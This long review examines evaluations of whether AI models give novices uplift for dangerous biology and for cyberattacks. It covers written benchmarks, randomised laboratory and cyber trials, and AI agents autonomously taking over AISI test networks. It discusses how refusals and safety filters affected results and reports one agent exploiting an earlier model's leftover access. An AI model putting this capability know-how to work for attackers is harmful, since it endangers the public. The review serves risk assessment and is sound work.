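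An agent that can interpret a result may still make a poor decision about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the start-up Gamow Labs that is separate from LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. Each agent saw the evidence available at the time and had to commit to a next step. The researchers marked its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

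The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Ryle described a similar difficulty, in which a person who has the right rule must still see that it applies. However, the marking criteria are based on one laboratory's decisions, and another competent laboratory might have chosen differently.

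### Plans on paper

Some tests require complete instructions for a piece of laboratory work, which involves planning as well as information. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI judge built from two grading models to score AI-written plans out of ten. A score below five means the plan lacks at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible plans by this standard in late 2024.

The institute checked selected plans in a laboratory and found them feasible, which is evidence that a plan with a good score can work. This does not show how often such plans would fail, because the institute may have selected the more promising ones. The result also depends on who does the laboratory work, since an experienced scientist can correct small faults in a plan almost without noticing.

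In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader at RAND for step-by-step laboratory instructions. They concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study, and that marking schemes had to deal better with clarity and the order of the steps. Beginners depend heavily on both because they are less able to repair a confusing plan.

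The institute also tested people and found that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is well above 1, which is strong evidence that AI helped with this written task.

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the AI group had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of success, not 4.7 times its success rate. If half the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would give the AI group a success rate of 82%, while 4.7 times the rate would be 235%, which is impossible. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare, as a few invented starting rates show.

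| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | Range, at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Times as likely to succeed, at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

The institute's trends report does not include the success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the real result. This matters for a threat model because most beginners would still lack a feasible plan after a rise from 5% to 20%, but few would after a rise from 50% to 82%.

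Earlier studies found less uplift. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* summarises a 2024 RAND experiment in which 12 teams each spent 80 hours planning a biological attack. Plans from teams with AI were not significantly more viable than those from teams with only the internet, but a study with 12 teams can easily miss a moderate difference. OpenAI ran a text-based study the same year, and *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with AI assistance, describes the early OpenAI and Anthropic studies as finding mild uplift or none. These early studies used much weaker models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

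### Novices with a chatbot and plenty of time

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published by Scale AI and SecureBio in February 2026, describes the most extensive of these studies of people working at a computer. The researchers used eight sets of tasks, including the virology test, LAB-Bench and World Class Bio. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a long virology project. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers, while the others had only ordinary internet search and similar sources.

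Ten participants without a scientific background, including English and film graduates, did the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The study therefore has many answers from few people, particularly for the question sets, where most questions had only two participants.

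AI raised scores on seven of the eight sets. Novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the human pathogen test. The overall odds ratio for a correct answer with AI was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Although this uplift was large, *Novice Uplift?* objects that absolute accuracy was still low, since it rose only from about 5% to about 17% after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with AI.

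Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and novices had up to 90. The comparison is still relevant to misuse, because someone planning an attack may well have more time than an expert taking a test. However, it is weak evidence that AI makes a novice as capable as an expert with the same amount of time.

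Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On SecureBio's test of general molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with AI scored 27.8%. A few participants found exam questions posted in full online, which makes this exception less meaningful.

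Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. People who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. AI therefore made confidence a slightly better guide to accuracy, but still a poor one.

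The study may underestimate the potential uplift, because more experienced or more trusting users might have got much more out of the same models. But deferring to the model works well on these tasks partly because they are fully written out, so a participant can paste one into a chatbot. A model's solo score is therefore a poor guide to how well deferring would work in a laboratory, where problems don't come written out.

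On the long virology project, the only set without a gain, participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups a published paper central to the task, and they suggest that AI had less to add because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, some of the gain on other tasks may have come from faster searching. But the project is poor evidence that AI cannot help with long projects, because only 15 people did it, some models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

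The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* argues that nearly all the tasks were too harmless to trigger any safeguards. SecureBio later found that Claude Opus 4 refused almost all of the human pathogen test, which makes that argument doubtful. But only 11% of the study's participants used Opus 4, so the 89.6% figure mostly reflects the use of models that refused less.

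### What a score can rule out

Ho and Berg argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does poorly on questions easier than the real work probably can't help much with that work, but one that does well may have all the useful abilities or only those the questions cover.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help an amateur. A model that could help has a 95% chance of passing the test, and one that could not has a 60% chance. If the model fails, the chance that it could help drops from 20% to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. Passing would be stronger evidence if fewer of the models that could not help were able to pass. Roughly for this reason, Ho and Berg give extra weight to the virology test, which is difficult and deals with practical problems.

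A low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious attempt at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, and the model's score on a set of computer-security tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A model that refuses to answer can also seem ignorant when it may know the answer, and another user may find a way to get it.

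The older tests can no longer provide this reassurance for the best models. Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025, models scored close to the maximum on most of the public sets, though not on the virology test. Even Code World Model, which did no better on the virology test than other open models, roughly matched the experts. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

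That relevance is still mostly theoretical. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the field, examining what the evaluations measure and how far the results are from an estimate of risk. A benchmark score describes how one model does on one set of questions, while a risk estimate also has to cover who might use the model, what they could do with its answers, and how many would try.

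Scores on the molecular biology test were about half as high when novices answered with a model's help as when the model answered alone. By 2025, models were beating experts at troubleshooting questions, yet they often gave wrong advice to the novices in that year's laboratory trial. One possible reason is that a benchmark question includes the details needed to answer it, while a novice's question may leave them out. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested gave more accurate advice, so some of the earlier errors were probably due to the models themselves.

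In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner compares the Scale AI and SecureBio study with the laboratory trial and concludes that AI is removing intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than physical ones. AI made a large difference to written answers but no statistically significant difference to completing the laboratory work, which supports the view that its effect is larger on written work. The comparison is weaker evidence about how fast each kind of obstacle is being removed, because both studies used models from about the same period. Question sets have tracked progress on written work over several years, but there is no comparable series of laboratory trials.

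Turner also points to a case that neither study covered, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Written ability would matter much more in that case, and manual skill much less. A high score on a planning test would therefore be more worrying, although the novice would still need someone to agree to do the work.

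## What happened when novices worked in a real laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to the leading AI models. This is the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, although written tests from the same period had suggested that the models would help a great deal.

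### Eight weeks with little guidance

For their trial, Hong and colleagues recruited adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so many already knew some biology. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a norm of 100. The researchers paid participants by the hour for up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours).

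Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read online forums but could not post on them or message friends for help. The AI group could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

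Participants had five tasks: handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

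The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, but very little guidance. Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it, which materials to use and how the equipment worked. They could try as often as they liked.

Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the scientists who scored them did not know who had used AI. The participants did know, which could have affected how hard they tried, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

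Before the work began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. They later relaxed the standard for virus production, but before they knew which participants were in which group. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, which might welcome a finding of little uplift. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the registration and blind scoring left little room for them to influence the main result.

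### Who finished what

The analysis counts dropouts as failures. The last column shows the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, with a 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
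| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a *P* value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have given a higher value.

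Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people may have stopped attending when their work was going badly, so comparing only those who stayed partly undoes the random assignment. Still, AI probably helped with this task, since AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

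More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or an AI model. Researchers had expected the task to be hard because beginners usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. Jia and colleagues' estimate that manual technique takes weeks to learn without supervision looks about right for this task.

The AI group lost its lead on the cloning task. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus needed only to succeed at cloning as well to complete the core tasks. Five of the nine internet users who produced the virus did so, compared with four of the 14 AI users. These numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance.

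Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the chance of completing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each one. But multiplying the overall rates for cloning and virus production gives about 2% for the internet group and 3% for the AI group, well below the actual completion rates of 6.6% and 5.2%. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the other too.

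Active Site is right that the main result is very sensitive to luck. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and changed the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group at every step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are not independent signs of uplift. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three, and the first step is simply starting the task, so one early lead can show up at several steps.

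A better analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. It put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Some of the people who got further might have finished with a few more weeks, but others may only have reached the same obstacle sooner.

### What the null result excludes

The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A commentary by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026) gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. An effect of that size is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results.

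The results provide much less evidence about smaller effects, because the trial had low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only about 6% of participants completed the tasks.

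The researchers recalculated the trial's statistical power using the success rate observed in the internet group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. The standard error of a difference between two success rates, which measures how much the difference varies by chance, is

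√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test, the true difference has to be about 2.5 standard errors. With 76 people in each group and rates of 6.6% and 20%, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points and the difference is 13.4 points, which is almost exactly 2.5 times as large. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a threefold rise or more. To detect a doubling with the same reliability, it would have needed about 250 people in each group. The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed, but it agrees well with the researchers' own figures.

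The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to do this work within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models had no effect.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed all the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They accounted for differences in participants' ability and assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with little data also draws on results from the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

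This combined analysis uses far more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. By then they knew that the main outcome showed no benefit and that results on four of the five tasks leaned towards AI. There are many reasonable ways to combine five tasks, and people who have seen the data may prefer one that shows something, even if they are trying to be fair. Registering an outcome in advance removes that choice. The researchers did try several versions of the model, which gave broadly similar combined estimates, and they described the benefit as uncertain.

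Help with the easier tasks can raise the average in the combined analysis without helping more people finish. For the core tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues write that their analysis likely rules out an effect larger than about 2.6-fold on an average task. The effect on a whole project could be larger, because gains can multiply across stages. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, the chance of passing all three would be 2.9 times as high. In this trial, however, the gains were uneven, and there was none for cloning.

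### How the novices used AI

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but this varied widely, and some hardly used the models. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in an experiment. The researchers found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture.

Non-verbal reasoning was a better predictor. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Previous laboratory experience, which was limited for nearly everyone, made no visible difference.

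Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This ranking may understate support for AI, because people who liked AI could split their votes among several models. Still, it makes sense that a beginner would rather watch somebody handle cells than read a description of it. Between the second week and the eighth, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

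Participants' chat records show that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers about cloning, which may be one reason for the results. AI users requested their cloning materials sooner than internet users did, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

### The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of the cloning task, using the AI users' chat records and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to make a planning choice that they could settle entirely on a computer. If they chose wrongly, the later work could not succeed, however skilfully they did it.

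Of the 77 AI users, 60 asked for materials, and the trial's researchers originally coded 56 of them as asking for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, which is 21% of the 56. On those figures, the hands-on work looks like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had planned the work in a way that could not succeed. That left 29 people with a workable plan. The same 12 successes are 41% of the 29, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be about twice what the original figures implied.

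This changes the explanation for the trial's null result more than it changes the result. At least for cloning, 31 of the 60 participants who requested materials were working from a plan that could not succeed, and better advice might have corrected it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift, which some people had taken as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back.

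Hands-on work remained a serious obstacle. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed. Some may have failed for reasons unrelated to manual skill, because participants also had to analyse their results on a computer before submitting them.

### Would better advice have been enough?

Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate could be 41%, but there are good reasons to treat this as a high estimate. The people who made a workable choice were not a random sample of the group. They had often done so despite poor advice, so they may have been more careful or better at spotting errors, qualities that would also help at the bench. The link between reasoning scores and success at cell culture makes this plausible.

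If the other 31 people had received correct advice and followed it, the result would have depended on how good they were at the hands-on work.

| Hands-on success among the other 31 | Extra successes | Total in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the 29 (41%) | 13 | 25 of 77 (32%) |
| Half as high (21%) | 6 | 18 of 77 (23%) |
| None would have succeeded | 0 | 12 of 77 (16%) |

In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning. Perfect advice on this one choice might therefore have given AI users a large advantage, a small one or none. The middle row seems more realistic than either extreme, but the recoded counts aren't enough to determine which is correct.

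Using each person's last attempt can also distort the 41%. Somebody might have started with a workable plan, failed at the bench several times and then switched to a wrong one. The recoding would count that person as having chosen badly, although hands-on difficulty came first, and this would make the 41% too high. Others may have corrected a wrong choice only in the final week and had little time left to practise. Their earlier mistake would not be counted, which would make the figure too low.

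The recoded counts above are for AI users, so a fair comparison requires recoding the internet users' notebooks in the same way. The original finding that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates can't replace that recoding, because the reanalysis showed that such requests were a poor guide to what people went on to use.

If internet users made the wrong choice just as often, the decision was difficult and AI did not make it easier. If they made it less often, the models may have misled people, and a better model would have to eliminate this disadvantage before it could give its users an advantage. At least 14 internet users must have chosen correctly, since 14 completed the task, but others may have chosen correctly and then failed in the lab work.

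Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the 2025 models made. The older models performed much worse than the newer ones on badly written prompts, which matters when the users are beginners. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could show greater uplift.

That expectation is reasonable for the planning choice, because a beginner can copy a correct answer into a plan. It is less certain for the rest of the task, where even a better model depends on what the user thinks to tell or show it.

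### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot had already tested beginners in a laboratory on a much smaller scale. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. All had access to the internet, and five chosen at random could also use o1, an OpenAI model. Their task was to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's.

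On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Even a gap this large could be due to chance in a group of ten. If AI had no effect and exactly four of the ten people were going to succeed, at least three of those four would end up in the AI group about 26% of the time. Most of the failures came on the second day.

After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. For the five without AI, the paper reports one more success, which would bring their total to two, but it gives the total as three.

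The second attempts are hard to interpret in any case, because the expert helped people who were stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the study as a trial run for their methods. They came to doubt that larger versions should aim for statistical significance, since participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the AI.

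The Active Site trial supports part of that argument. Its main comparison was inconclusive even with 153 participants, and researchers have since learned more about why people failed from the chat records and notebooks than from the success rates. But they still need a comparison group to measure uplift.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room to see uplift. This works well if AI has a large effect. But if AI only doubles a success rate of 6%, a very hard task produces too few successes to measure the effect reliably, as happened to Active Site.

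While preparing the Los Alamos study, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting beginners to find it easier to follow. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this error, but volunteers then complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

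*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that a confident mistake does more damage at the bench than in a written test, because it can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely. The Active Site cloning task partly supports the point about wasted time, since a wrong choice at the computer made all the careful work after it useless. But the red-button mistake in the commentary's title came from one early system, and the researchers fixed it within the same project by changing the model.

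### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute also studies how using AI affects people's success in the laboratory, and says it aims to publish more of its results. It has briefly reported that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, which shows that a beginner can turn a model's advice into physical results. That finding alone does not measure uplift, because some beginners succeed without AI. In the Active Site trial, 14 people succeeded at molecular cloning using only the internet.

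The institute found that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, which may not conflict with the Active Site results. For each standard deviation of extra AI use, Hong and colleagues estimated 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit from heavier use remains possible. Alternatively, persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks. A trial could test these two explanations by randomly giving some AI users much more training and encouragement to use the models.

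### From paid volunteers to real offenders

Some features of the Active Site trial made success easier than it would be for somebody working in secret. Participants had a stocked laboratory, pay and no reason to hide their work. Some of the core tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. Participants did not have to carry their own product from one task into the next, so even the nine people who succeeded at all three had not completed a whole project.

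Other features made success harder, including the eight-week limit and a ban on studying at home. METR thinks trials like this may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because many participants were slow to learn to use the models well and other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. Nobody yet knows which set of differences matters more.

The age of the models is a more pressing problem. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants got access to one of them only four days before the end. METR's commentary proposes running such trials about every six months to check what the written tests suggest, and Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the work. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the 2025 trial when it described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

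The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's commentary attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of people who can run such studies, since the cost is comparable to that of a leading written test. It adds that giving participants another model is straightforward once they have been recruited. A repeat could therefore give one group a 2025 model, another a 2026 model, and a third only the internet. If wrong advice was the main problem in 2025, many more users of the newer model should complete the cloning task. If they make the right choice but still fail at the bench as often as before, they lack manual skill.

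## Do the same limits hold for cyberattacks?

Breaking into a computer network takes no manual skill. The attacker reads what is on the screen, decides what to try next and types commands. An AI agent can do all of this itself, so its user may need only enough skill to start it and give it a goal. In laboratory biology, by contrast, a chatbot can only coach the person at the bench, like Pat, the ski instructor who teaches stunts he can't do.

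In a trial that ended in January 2026, people with chatbots did little better at simulated cyberattacks than people without them. By December 2026, the best models were taking over a well-secured test network with no human help.

### People with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted computer-security challenges. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the control group had no AI.

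The main test was three challenges, each a complete simulated attack with several stages. AI had mostly insignificant effects on end-to-end success. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI, so those challenges could reveal only a very large uplift.

On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. An uplift of 18 points would matter a great deal, but with groups of this size it is hard to tell whether it is real. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and their completion rates were 38% and 20%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, and the 18-point gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. If both uplift estimates had a standard error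 of 10 points, the 13-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 14 points.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the comparison would understate how much time it saved the others.

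### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack.

To see why the difference matters, suppose 100 novices attempt a five-stage attack, and half of those who reach each stage pass it.

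| Effect of AI | Pass the first stage | Complete all five stages |
|---|---|---|
| None (50% pass each stage) | 50 | 3 |
| Onboarding only (90% pass the first stage) | 90 | 6 |
| Execution (70% pass each stage) | 70 | 17 |

The execution help produces almost three times as many complete attacks as the onboarding help, although the onboarding help would seem more dangerous if only the first stage were measured. The total in the onboarding row may even be too high, because people who need help to start may be worse than average at the later stages.

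A short trial could also underestimate onboarding. Participants had eight hours, but a beginner who gets past the first obstacle at home might stay interested and practise for months. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

Refusals reduced the help that participants received. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-ups. The Active Site trial had switched off the safety filters, so the RAND results are closer to what an ordinary customer would have experienced in 2025, but they may understate the help available from a model without safeguards.

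Refusals alone probably don't explain the failures on the harder challenges, because the other half of the AI group met no refusals and almost nobody finished. But some people in that half may have given up before reaching a question that a model would refuse.

### The same challenges without the novices

RAND then gave the challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stalled.

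Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. However, the agents in their comparison also used newer models than the chatbots, so the difference may not be due to the agents alone.

| | Models from 2025 | Models available in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a chatbot | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges | RAND did not test this |
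| Agents | RAND did not test this | Solved every challenge |

The empty cells make it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from delegation. Better models were probably necessary, since agents in 2025 still did badly on the UK institute's test networks. But with better advice alone, novices would still have had to carry out every step themselves.

At least one agent also had a head start, because it found and used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The head start also made that run faster and cheaper than it would have been on a fresh target.

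RAND's researchers also ran the agents themselves, so the follow-up did not test whether novices could do the same. A competition run by the security-training company Hack The Box gives some reason to doubt that they could. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes results from 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that in early 2026, people could need skill to get good work out of an agent.

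### Why a trial of assisted people can miss delegation

A person who attacks a system with a chatbot's advice has to decide what to ask, judge the answer, act on it and describe what happened to the chatbot. If they do these things badly, a better model may hardly improve the result.

Suppose a task has ten steps. The model gives correct advice 95% of the time, and a novice carries out correct advice properly 80% of the time. The novice then has a 76% chance of passing each step and about a 6% chance of passing all ten. An agent that carries out its own decisions without error has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. If a new model is correct 99% of the time, the novice's chance rises to about 10% and the agent's to about 90%. The novice's gain is too small for most trials of assisted novices to detect, but the risk from delegating the task to an agent has risen by 30 percentage points.

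The example assumes that the human only hinders the model. But an expert could also catch the model's mistakes, so the best results might come from an expert and an agent together. The assumption is more realistic for novices. Those who used models to answer written biology questions often scored lower than the models did alone.

Uplift also depends on the kind of AI access. The RAND trial tested access to 2025 chatbots, so its null results do not set an upper limit on what a person could achieve by handing the task to an agent. This matters for policy because uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing the most capable models (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A future trial could add a group with access to agents. If agents replace skill, novices in that group should do almost as well as technical participants.

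### How quickly the test networks fell

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on their own on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attack and defence. Its December 2025 trends report gave results for the first three of nine stages on one range. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two. AISI tested each stage separately, so these failures occurred even though the models didn't have to link the stages into one attack.

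AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete success on The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models RAND used, and it solved RAND's challenges quickly, but that did not mean it could take over even a weakly defended network from start to finish.

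A success rate of three in ten can be enough on a cyber range, because the attacker can start again without penalty and needs to succeed only once. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range. AISI later reported that a newer version was the first model to complete both. The institute then built harder ranges.

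| AISI's report | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First three of nine stages | Leading models of 2025 | Growing success on the easiest stage, little on the others |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Completed in all 11 runs that finished |
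| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed in all 12 runs |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders had not put there. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and making their own tools. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

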